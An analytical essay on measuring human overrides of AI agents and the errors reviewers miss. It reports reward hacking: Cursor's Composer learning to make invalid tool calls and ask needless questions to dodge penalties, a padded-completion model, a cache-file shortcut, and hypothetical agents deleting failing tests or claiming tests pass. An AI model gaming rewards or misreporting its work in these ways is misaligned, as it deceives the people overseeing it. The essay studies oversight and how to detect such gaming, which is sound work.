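Somebody also has to correct the record that caused the false alert. Of the 48 allergy alerts that doctors marked as inaccurate, 40 were rightly overridden, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. But staff corrected only one of the allergy records while the patients were in intensive care, so the next doctor to order the same drug could get the same false warning and have to override it again.

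## What happens when a product or model is optimised to lower these rates?

Once a company rewards people or software for a low override rate, the rate can fall without the work getting any better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in data tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Here the pattern is that better agents get fewer overrides, which holds reasonably well until somebody tries to push the rate down. The rate can then also fall because the agent avoids tasks it tends to get wrong, users can't find the undo button, or reviewers check less.

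The model can cause such a fall if its training rewards it for users' reactions. The product team can do so by changing what users see and can click, and reviewers and their managers can do so by changing how carefully people check.

### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, partly on what users do with its work. The method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs with a number called the reward and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding environments. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so Cursor added a training loop that runs on real users:

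1. Cursor puts a version of the model, called a checkpoint, into the live product and records how users respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
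5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle lets it train each version on reactions to that version's own output. Training on reactions to an older version would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions side by side on real usage. Agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. More importantly, those two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so the test shows that the training improved what it rewarded but is weaker evidence that the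 code got better.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer calls tools to read files, run commands and so on. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose a model gets a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of completing some task. Real attempts then get −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Broken tool calls are dropped from the data and get no reward, so training never discourages them and they gradually replace real attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, attempting the task is always at least as good.

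Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found this problem. A rise in broken calls would be fairly easy to see in Cursor's other monitoring, because the company tracks tool errors for each tool and model and, according to Heule and Katz, gets alerts when expected errors rise well above their usual level.

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

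An agent can improve its retention rate by asking questions on risky tasks instead of attempting them. Suppose it gets 800 easy tasks and 200 risky ones, and makes one edit per task it attempts. Users keep 90% of its edits on easy tasks and 40% on risky ones, so its overall retention rate is 80%. If the agent asks questions on half of the risky tasks, and users then do those tasks themselves, the overall rate rises to about 84%, even though users keep the same share of its edits on each type of task.

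| | Agent edits on every task | Agent asks on 100 risky tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits made | 1,000 | 900 |
| Edits kept | 800 | 760 |
| Retention rate | 80% | 84.4% |

The agent has completed 40 fewer tasks, yet its retention rate looks better. If it asked on only 44 of the 200 risky tasks, the rate would rise by 2.28% in relative terms, the same as the gain in Cursor's test. Cursor says it corrected this problem, so its gain may have had a different cause. Even so, a figure like Keep Rate, Cursor's measure of how much agent code survives, should always be reported with the number of edits attempted.

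### Showing fewer suggestions

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, its completion model, which predicts the developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

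0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model trained on this reward should therefore stay silent whenever it estimates a lower chance. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. A developer who used to see 1,000 suggestions and accept 300 would now see 790 and accept 303. She would have about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, which is a real benefit, but someone looking only at the acceptance rate might think the model had become much more useful at writing code.

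The reward also doesn't distinguish good suggestions from ones that merely look good. A subtly wrong suggestion that developers accept 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.15, while a correct but unfamiliar one that they accept 20% of the time gets −0.05, so training would favour the wrong suggestion.

A product team can get a similar increase without changing the model, by raising the threshold a suggestion must pass before users see it. GitHub's Copilot reportedly had a filter in 2022 that skipped any suggestion scoring below 15%. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova tested a filter in a coding assistant at their research centre (*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, 2025). It used signals such as typing speed and recent acceptances to block requests that seemed unlikely to lead to an accepted suggestion. Acceptance rose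 from 18.4% to 34.2% with the same language model.

The filter blocked 768 of the 2,190 requests in the second period, and when these are counted, acceptance rose only from 18.4% to 22.2%. The filter also explains only part of the rise to 34.2% among suggestions shown. In an offline test, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. Blocking at those rates would have raised the first period's acceptance rate to about 27%. The remaining 7 points probably came from changes in the work or in people's habits, as only nine people used the assistant regularly and the comparison was between two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups.

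*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports that better timing also raised acceptance in the same setting. Waiting a fixed time before showing a suggestion raised the rate from 4.9% to 15.4%, and adapting the delay to the developer raised it to 18.6%. Rejections of suggestions that nobody had read fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. The higher acceptance rate reflects an improvement users would notice, because suggestions no longer appeared just as they resumed typing.

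A rising acceptance rate needs to be read together with the number of suggestions, because a product can raise the rate by showing fewer. Snowflake, a data-platform company, reported in August 2026 that acceptance of its SQL completions rose from 17.8% to 26.35% with a new model that also made 20% more suggestions, so showing fewer can't explain the increase. If usage was similar in the two weeks it compared, users accepted about 78% more suggestions.

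*The Golden Metrics*, by Nick, proposes counting accepted characters per opportunity to make a suggestion, including opportunities when the tool showed nothing, so that a tool can't improve its score by withholding suggestions. Nick wrote it for Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, so his claims about rival products need independent checking, but the arithmetic is sound. About a third of opportunities come in the middle of a line, where developers accept a smaller share of suggestions. Suppose they accept 10% there and 35% elsewhere. A tool that always makes a suggestion has an acceptance rate of about 27%. One that skips the middle of lines has a rate of 35%, even though it loses every suggestion developers would have accepted there.

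He claims that nobody can substantially raise characters per opportunity by cutting corners. GitHub's experience makes me doubt that. GitHub had found that optimising for acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well. An early version of its new model, trained with reinforcement learning, then wrote overly long completions padded with comments, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Characters per opportunity would go up whenever a developer accepted one of these padded completions.

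### Hidden buttons and review quotas

People can only override an agent if the product gives them a way. Suppose users want to undo 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions, and a redesign moves the undo button into a submenu, where they find it only 60% of the time. The undo rate drops from 5% to 3%. Users live with the other 20 actions or repair them by hand, and the log may not connect those repairs with the agent. A support team with a target for keeping conversations with its bot can lower its handoff rate in a similar way, by having the bot ask three more questions before it offers a human.

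A redesign like this may not be meant to lower the undo rate, since designers move buttons for many reasons. A team can check its effect by giving the new layout to a random half of users. If that half uses undo less but makes more manual repairs and complaints than the other half, moving the button caused the difference.

Quotas on review speed lower override rates by reducing the attention reviewers give each item. In an invented example, an agent has a 5% error rate, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and override 1% of its correct outputs. When a manager doubles the number of items each reviewer must clear per day, reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, while the other two rates stay the same.

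| | Old quota | Doubled quota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 70 |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The manager sees twice the output and a lower override rate, but 3.5 times as many errors get through. How far detection would fall depends on the work, and a reviewer with time to spare might still catch the same share of errors.

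Setting a minimum override rate causes problems too. If a manager who suspects rubber-stamping requires every reviewer to override at least 5% of items, reviewers can comply most easily by rewording a few greetings. The override rate then reaches 5% whether or not anyone reads more carefully.

### Do users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, or gaming the reward, is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to scoring. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas users of a live product are trying to get work done and won't put up with cheating, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

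This is persuasive for tricks that waste the user's time. Someone who asks for a bug fix and gets a fourth clarifying question will be annoyed and may complain or switch models. It also fits a later case from Cursor's simulated training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that was supposed to rewrite a deleted function but instead recovered its signature from a leftover cache file. No user was there to object, and Cursor found the problem with monitoring tools.

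However, the reward was built from users' reactions and still favoured both of the reported tricks. Cursor's monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions, and its staff then had to repair the reward. A trick can serve as a bug report only if somebody is looking for it. The argument also depends on a condition that is in doubt, since a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

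Training on user feedback clearly fails for errors that users don't notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit that introduces a security hole counts as a success if nobody finds the hole until months later. Suppose that when a data file is missing, one version of an agent writes code that stops with a visible error, and 10% of users complain, while another writes code that silently carries on with an empty table, and 4% complain. Training on complaints favours the second version, which is more dangerous. It also favours a summary that confidently says all the tests pass when they don't, if users tend to believe it.

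The argument also leaves out people who never react to the agent's work. A developer may be happy with code that a colleague has to untangle next year, or that charges a customer twice. And if users approve work by reflex, their approvals go into the training data as positive feedback, so weak review affects what the next version learns as well as letting the current version's mistakes through.

The test suites that each checkpoint must pass offer some protection, because they don't depend on users noticing errors. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that CursorBench uses tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions and also grades code quality and the agent's behaviour. Such tests can catch silent errors of the kinds they cover. A pass-or-fail score could still miss the broken tool calls, because a model gets the same score whether it abandons a task or attempts it and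 fails.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. She will probably notice broken features more often. But if she checks only the finished feature, she won't notice that the agent deleted a failing test to finish it.

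## How can the errors that nobody corrected be estimated?

In an override log, an error that a reviewer approved looks the same as a correct output. To count such errors, a team needs evidence from outside the log, which it can get in four main ways.

| Method | What the team does | Main cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors | Plants known errors among ordinary items and counts how many reviewers catch | Writing realistic errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
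| Second look | Has someone else check a random sample of accepted work | Expert time | Errors that the second person also misses |
| Delayed outcomes | Links accepted work to later reverts, complaints, refunds and incidents | Waiting, and linking records | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Silent running | Has the agent decide the same cases as staff, without effect, and compares the answers | Staff still do all the work | Mistakes that the agent and the staff share |

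### Seeded errors at airport checkpoints

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing the method to keep screeners diligent and record their responses. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. If she misses a projection, she gets a message saying so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

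The method seems to measure a real skill. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projections did better in these tests, and a projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing.

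However, screeners caught a smaller share of real items (79%) than of projections. A planted-error test can therefore rank reviewers correctly but overstate how many real errors they catch.

Projections can also show when attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study in which checkpoint screeners caught fewer projections after ten minutes when their workload was high. It is less clear whether projections make screeners better. Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

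### Errors that are too easy

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 projected images. The screeners found about a third of them unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for projections onto loose items in a tray and 8% for projections into bags. The researchers warn that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons.

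Reviewers of an agent's work could also learn to recognise planted errors if one colleague writes them all in a similar style, or if the team reuses them. The agent's own past mistakes are probably the best source of errors to plant, especially those that reviewers missed and somebody found later.

The estimate can change greatly depending on which errors are used to measure the detection rate. If an agent has a 3% override rate and a 1% false override rate, a 75% detection rate implies an error rate of 2.7%, while an 8% detection rate implies 29%. Those were the detection rates for the easiest and hardest tasks in the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

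Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, because those images no longer separate good screeners from poor ones. Planted errors used to estimate an agent's error rate should instead be as hard to catch, on average, as the agent's real errors, because a set that is too hard makes the agent look worse than it is.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, where they propose measuring oversight at AI companies by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. They note that US clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside those of real patients. AI companies have tested their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues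 report that no company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. If an agent makes 1 error per 1,000 items and the team plants 20 more in the same 1,000, reviewers see errors 21 times as often. The measured detection rate may therefore be higher than the rate in months when the team plants none.

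The detection rate a team measures by planting errors depends on where it plants them. Suppose reviewers see 40% of an agent's work and catch 30% of the errors in what they see. The team will measure a rate of 30% if it plants errors only in the reviewers' queue, but 12% if it plants them across all the work. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting errors across all agent activity, so that the result includes work that never reaches a reviewer.

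### Keeping planted errors harmless

Unlike a projected image of a gun, a planted refund decision could pay out real money. Anthropic avoided this problem in its experiment with 1,053 testers by changing only the text on the screen. A support system can similarly block every planted reply, even if the reviewer approves it, and then show her the genuine draft. Planted code needs an automatic block on merging, because colleagues could start building on it within minutes.

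Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted, as airports do with their screeners, gives them useful feedback and keeps anyone from believing the error was real. It also teaches them what planted errors look like, so the team needs a steady supply of new ones.

The team also has to keep planted errors out of its ordinary statistics. If it adds 200 planted errors, 60 of them overridden, to 10,000 real items with a 3% override rate, the combined override rate is 3.5% and the estimated error rate rises from 6.9% to 8.7%, even though the agent made no more errors. Approved planted errors would do more lasting damage if they entered the agent's training data as examples of good work.

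### A worked estimate

Suppose that people override 3% of an agent's outputs, including 1% of the correct ones. The team plants 200 errors and reviewers catch 60. The detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The formula for correcting an override rate gives

*e* = (3% − 1%) / (30% − 1%) ≈ 6.9%

Of every 1,000 outputs, about 69 are wrong. Reviewers catch 21 of these and miss 48. They also override 9 correct outputs, for a total of 30 overrides.

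| If the true detection rate is | 24% | 30% | 37% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 8.7% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Errors that pass unnoticed, per 1,000 outputs | 66 | 48 | 35 |

This range reflects only chance variation with 200 planted errors. The false override rate affects the estimate even more here. If it were 0.5%, the estimated error rate would be 8.5%, and if it were 2%, the estimate would be 3.6%.

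The team can check the overrides directly instead of relying on the false override rate. If about 21 of the 30 overrides per 1,000 outputs fixed a real error, and reviewers catch 30% of errors, there are about 70 errors per 1,000 outputs. This agrees with the formula apart from rounding.

Planting 200 errors takes about 6,900 items at the rate the European airport used, one projection per 34 bags. Two hundred errors are enough to assess a team of ten reviewers together, but not individually, since each reviewer would see only about 20. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from 15% to 52%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication. Scores with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required 159 to 324 projections.

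### A second look at accepted work

A team can also draw a random sample of accepted outputs and have someone else check them carefully. This check finds the agent's real errors, so the team doesn't have to worry about whether they are realistic.

In the worked example, reviewers accept 970 of every 1,000 outputs, and 48 of those (5%) are wrong. A checker who examined 300 accepted outputs and caught every error would find about 15. The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted outputs is 3% to 8%, or roughly 30 to 78 unnoticed errors per 1,000 outputs. Adding the 21 errors that reviewers caught to the estimated 48 they missed gives the same 6.9% error rate, without planting any errors.

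If the checker instead found 30 errors in the 300, about 97 per 1,000 would be going unnoticed, and reviewers would be catching only 18% of the agent's errors. The team would then know that its planted errors were too easy to catch.

The sample has to be random. Anthropic's figures for harm in flagged sessions, for example, can't show how common harm is across all sessions. Mixing in some overridden outputs without marking them also helps, because the checker then can't assume that a colleague has approved everything she sees, and the team can check the overrides at the same time.

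At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours. Estimating the rate of rare errors takes far more checks, since 300 would find only one or two errors if 0.5% of accepted outputs contained an unnoticed one. A team can check a larger share of risky work, such as refunds, and a smaller share of routine replies, as long as it weights the results by how common each type is.

The second person will also miss errors. If she catches 60% of them, she finds 9 instead of 15, and the estimate drops from 48 unnoticed errors per 1,000 to 29. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and calls for supervision while the agent works. For a second look, this means giving the checker the agent's actions and the original records as well as its output.

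### Estimating what two checkers both missed

If two people check the same items separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark.

Suppose two checkers examine the same 400 accepted replies. Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ana's 20, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the errors, there are 25 in total (20 × 15 / 12). Together they found 23, so both missed about 2.

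This assumes that Ben is no more likely to find the errors Ana found than the ones she missed. Usually some errors are obvious to both and others are invisible to both, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. In Anthropic's experiment, the true number of dangerous commands was 1,053. Testers refused 143, the automated check blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists. Capture–recapture gives a total of 978 (143 × 937 / 137), which is only 7% too low. But it implies that 35 commands got past both safeguards, the number a team most wants to know, when in fact 110 did.

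The estimate can also be too high. If Ana concentrates on prices and Ben on tone, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they find nearly every error. Two AI checkers are more likely to make the estimate too low, especially if they run on the same model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may even share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

### Delayed outcomes

Some errors surface after approval, when a colleague reverts the code, a customer complains, or a system breaks. To count them, the team gives each accepted output an identifier, waits for a set time such as 30 days, and looks for later events linked to it. Once the records are linked, the method covers every output and takes hardly any staff time.

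The result is a minimum. If 12 of the 48 unnoticed errors per 1,000 outputs surface within 30 days, the team will measure an error rate of 1.2% instead of 4.8%. Which errors surface also depends on whom they hurt. Customers will probably report a refund that is 50 dollars too small but not one that is 50 dollars too large.

Studies of what later happens to agent-written code have counted different events over different periods. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes one study that counted further changes to each pull request's most-changed file within 90 days. The study found no agent whose code needed more of these changes than human code, although people reverted pull requests from one agent, Devin, more often. Another study found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by another pull request that fixed them, a higher share than for human pull requests.

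Whether agents look worse than people can depend on which event a study counts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares the measurement choices of several such studies. One of them found that agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but received corrective changes at about 1.5 times the rate. A team that measured only survival would have seen little difference. In another study, people mostly changed AI-generated files to add features, so counting every change as a correction would make the AI's code look much worse than it was.

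To avoid treating every later change as a correction, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counts only those that human checkers and a language model have confirmed as fixes, and compares them with fixes to human pull requests under the same conditions. It also cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Complaints and refunds need the same kind of checking, since a customer may return a product for reasons unrelated to the bot's answer.

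A team can combine this method with a second look. If the second look implies 48 unnoticed errors per 1,000 outputs and 12 of those surface by themselves, about one in four unnoticed errors surfaces. The team can then estimate each month's total with little extra work by multiplying the number that surface by four. The team needs to repeat the second look whenever the agent, the customers or the complaints process changes.

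### Running the agent silently beside people

While an agent runs in shadow mode, staff can decide the same live cases without seeing its answers, so a habit of agreeing with the agent can't affect their decisions. The framework by Weber and Taneja has a similar early stage, in which drafts stay isolated until a supervisor has reviewed them all. This protects customers equally well, but the supervisor sees the agent's answer before forming her own, so this stage still produces an override rate.

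Suppose the agent and the staff give the same answer to 920 of 1,000 refund requests. A third person judges the other 80 without knowing who gave which answer. She finds that the agent alone was wrong in 45, the staff alone in 30, and both in 5. The agent therefore made at least 50 errors and the staff at least 35. The staff figure is useful because a 5% error rate for the agent is less worrying if the staff are wrong 3.5% of the time than if they are never wrong.

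The 920 matching answers may also include errors, for example if the agent and the staff both relied on an outdated policy page. If reviewers check 200 of them and find 4 errors, about 18 of the 920 are wrong. The error rates then rise to 6.8% for the agent and 5.3% for the staff.

Silent running takes a lot of staff time because employees still do the whole job and someone has to settle disagreements between their work and the agent's. It suits the period before a rollout, though a team could continue it afterwards on a small random share of cases. It works better for single decisions than for long tasks. If the agent would have asked the customer for an order number and the employee didn't, the conversation follows the employee's path, and nobody learns how the customer would have answered the agent. A coding agent can finish the job in a separate copy of the codebase, but two different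 programs may both be correct, so someone has to judge the agent's version rather than just check whether it matches the employee's.

### Review time as a warning sign

Most review tools can record how long an item was open before someone approved it. A 300-word reply takes over a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so a reviewer who approves it in three seconds has probably not read it. Uniform times are also suspicious. If a reviewer spends four seconds on both a one-line greeting and a page-long refund decision, the content doesn't seem to affect her.

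A reviewer's activity is a poorer guide than time to whether they caught an error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. A tool that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention would therefore mark some careful reviewers as idle.

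Still, a short review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. A support employee may approve a reply in three seconds because she spoke to the customer that morning. A better display can also speed people up without making them less accurate, as in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either, since she may have left the item open while she got a coffee. If her manager sets a minimum time, she will learn to leave items open on purpose.

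Review times are most useful for deciding which approvals to recheck. A team could have someone recheck 100 of the fastest approvals and 100 random ones of the same type. If the fast ones contain more errors, the reviewers are hurrying. If not, the reviewers are probably quick because the items are easy, although a checker who sees only the finished text could miss the same errors the reviewers missed.

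## How should these rates enter a decision to expand an agent's autonomy?

A team that logs overrides and has estimated how many errors its reviewers miss still needs a rule for acting on those figures. Few organisations have published such a rule in enough detail to check. The Digital Apprentice, a framework by Weber and Taneja, is an exception because it gives the conditions for more autonomy as formulas.

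### A promotion rule, step by step

The framework grants autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent might send appointment reminders by itself while a person still approves its refund decisions. Each skill is at one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe-only | Studies records of people's work and produces nothing | Guides what the agent infers |
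| Sandbox | Writes drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Writes output meant for use | Approves each output before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Does the work alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

Moving from observing to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, the team divides the agent's outputs into consecutive, non-overlapping windows of *N* outputs and calculates the correction rate, the share of outputs in each window that a person had to correct. Promotion requires all of the following:

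1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is at or below a fixed limit.
3. If the team has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs pass it.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose a team uses windows of 100 outputs and a limit of 5%, and the correction rates in four successive windows are 12%, 9%, 7% and 4%. The agent qualifies for more autonomy after the fourth window, because 4% is below both the initial 12% and the limit. These numbers are hypothetical, since Weber and Taneja don't specify a window size or limits.

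The agent automatically loses a tier if its correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if new requests look too different from the ones it has handled before. To regain the tier, it has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because a needless demotion wastes some staff time, while a mistaken promotion exposes customers to errors.

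Meeting the first condition, a lower correction rate than three windows earlier, is weak evidence that an agent has improved. If people steadily correct 5% of an agent's outputs, random variation alone makes the rate lower than three windows earlier in about 43% of checks. The condition can also keep an excellent agent from gaining autonomy, because if reviewers corrected nothing three windows ago, the rate can't be lower now.

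Repeated checks also make a weak agent more likely to qualify by chance. An agent with a steady correction rate of 8% has an 18% chance of meeting the 5% limit in any one window of 100, and a 16% chance of also having a lower rate than in the earlier window. Over ten checks, it has a more than 80% chance of qualifying at least once. If the agent had to meet the limit in three windows in a row, its chance of doing so in any given three would be 0.6%. The person who authorises the promotion should also know how many earlier checks the agent failed.

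Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring reviewers and planting errors to guard against inattentive review, but the conditions for promotion include neither measure. An agent can therefore still qualify when its reviewers approve everything. A team could add a condition that reviewers caught at least a set share of recent planted errors.

There is little evidence for the framework. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, one language model wrote answers and another scored them on six aspects of quality. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned an expert's material into structured guidance. No person checked those scores, and no agent moved between tiers, so the pilot doesn't test whether the promotion rule can identify reliable agents. Weber and Taneja present the pilot only as an illustration of how the system works.

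Other schemes rely less on human reactions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a cloud provider's network. To be promoted, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: the human override rate, the success rate, the repair time, the share of unnecessary or wrong actions, and the frequency of automatic rollbacks. Inattentive review is less dangerous here because the system tests the network after each repair and reverses the repair if the test fails, whether or not a person objects. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds, and the results, such as resolving over 90% of well-understood faults, are self-reported.

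*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, does not include human overrides in its requirements. An agent gains a level of autonomy for one class of tasks when it does well enough on a reference set of tests, and loses it automatically if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade. It seems wise to use both tests and overrides, because reviewer fatigue doesn't affect test results, while overrides can sometimes reveal that the user wanted something else, which tests can't.

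### What 300 items without an override show

If reviewers examine 300 outputs and override none, the 95% upper bound on the true override rate is about 1%. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no overrides is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. When there are no overrides, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of items.

The bound on the error rate is higher than the bound on the override rate, because reviewers miss some errors. If they catch half of the errors and override no correct outputs, an override rate of 1% corresponds to an error rate of 2%. If some overrides were mistaken, the bound on the error rate would be lower, so it is cautious to assume that none were.

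| Detection rate | Upper bound on errors after 300 items without an override | Items without an override needed to show an error rate below 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1% | About 670 |
| 50% | 2.0% | About 1,200 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | About 4,400 |

The table treats the detection rate as known. Three overrides among the 300 items would raise the bound on the override rate to about 2.6%, which would also raise every bound on the error rate.

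The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of agents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a separate benchmark. In both datasets, taking earlier failures into account improved predictions of later ones. The analysis was exploratory and some of the labels were provisional, but the result is plausible, since an agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the mistake.

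If 300 actions come from 30 sessions of ten actions each, and each session goes either entirely well or entirely badly, the team effectively has 30 observations. The upper bound on the override rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Most data will fall between this case and fully independent actions, so a cautious team would count sessions or customers instead of single actions.

The 300 items must also resemble the work the agent will do after promotion. For example, 300 password resets without an override are almost no evidence of how well it will handle refunds.

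### What the approval step is worth

The override rate is a poor measure of an agent's error rate, and so of whether the agent is good enough. But justified overrides directly measure how many errors reviewers stop, and whether an approval step is worth keeping depends on that number. If reviewers correct 10 real errors in 1,000 replies, removing the step would let about 10 more errors through. That holds whether they miss 10 other errors or 100, because missed errors already reach customers.

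If a team reviews 1,000 replies at a minute each and stops 10 errors, it spends 100 minutes per error, or 50 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. Review is worth the money if a typical wrong reply costs the company more than that. If reviewers also miss 100 errors, those are a bigger problem, and the team should improve the check or withdraw the agent whatever it decides about the approval step.

The average harm estimated from a sample can leave out rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 would delete a customer's records, a team will probably see none in a sample of 300. The decision to require human approval for irreversible actions should therefore depend on the possible damage, even if reviewers have never rejected one.

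### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose a team replaces its agent with a new version and compares 1,000 tasks from each.

| | Old version: overrides | New version: overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Hard tasks | 30 of 100 (30%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| All tasks | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) |

The new version has a lower override rate on both types of task, but its overall rate is almost twice as high because half of its tasks are hard. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it is quite likely during a rollout because people give harder work to an agent they trust more. A rule that demotes any agent with an override rate above 10% would demote the better version here. A worse agent could also look better if users stopped giving it hard tasks.

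The simplest remedy is to compare the versions within each type of task. To get a single figure, the team can apply the new version's rates to the old mix of tasks, which gives 6.1% instead of 7.5%. Somebody has to classify each task before the agent starts it, because if "hard" means that the task needed many edits, easy tasks that a bad agent does poorly will be counted as hard.

Comparing rates within task types doesn't help if the hard tasks have become harder, but random assignment does. The software picks a version at random for each incoming task before anyone has looked at it, so on average both versions get the same mix of tasks, even in ways nobody recorded. Reviewers shouldn't know which version they are reviewing. If the same person works with both, a bad experience with one may make her suspicious of the other, so some teams may prefer to assign each user to a single version.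 That requires more users, because outputs reviewed by the same person aren't independent.

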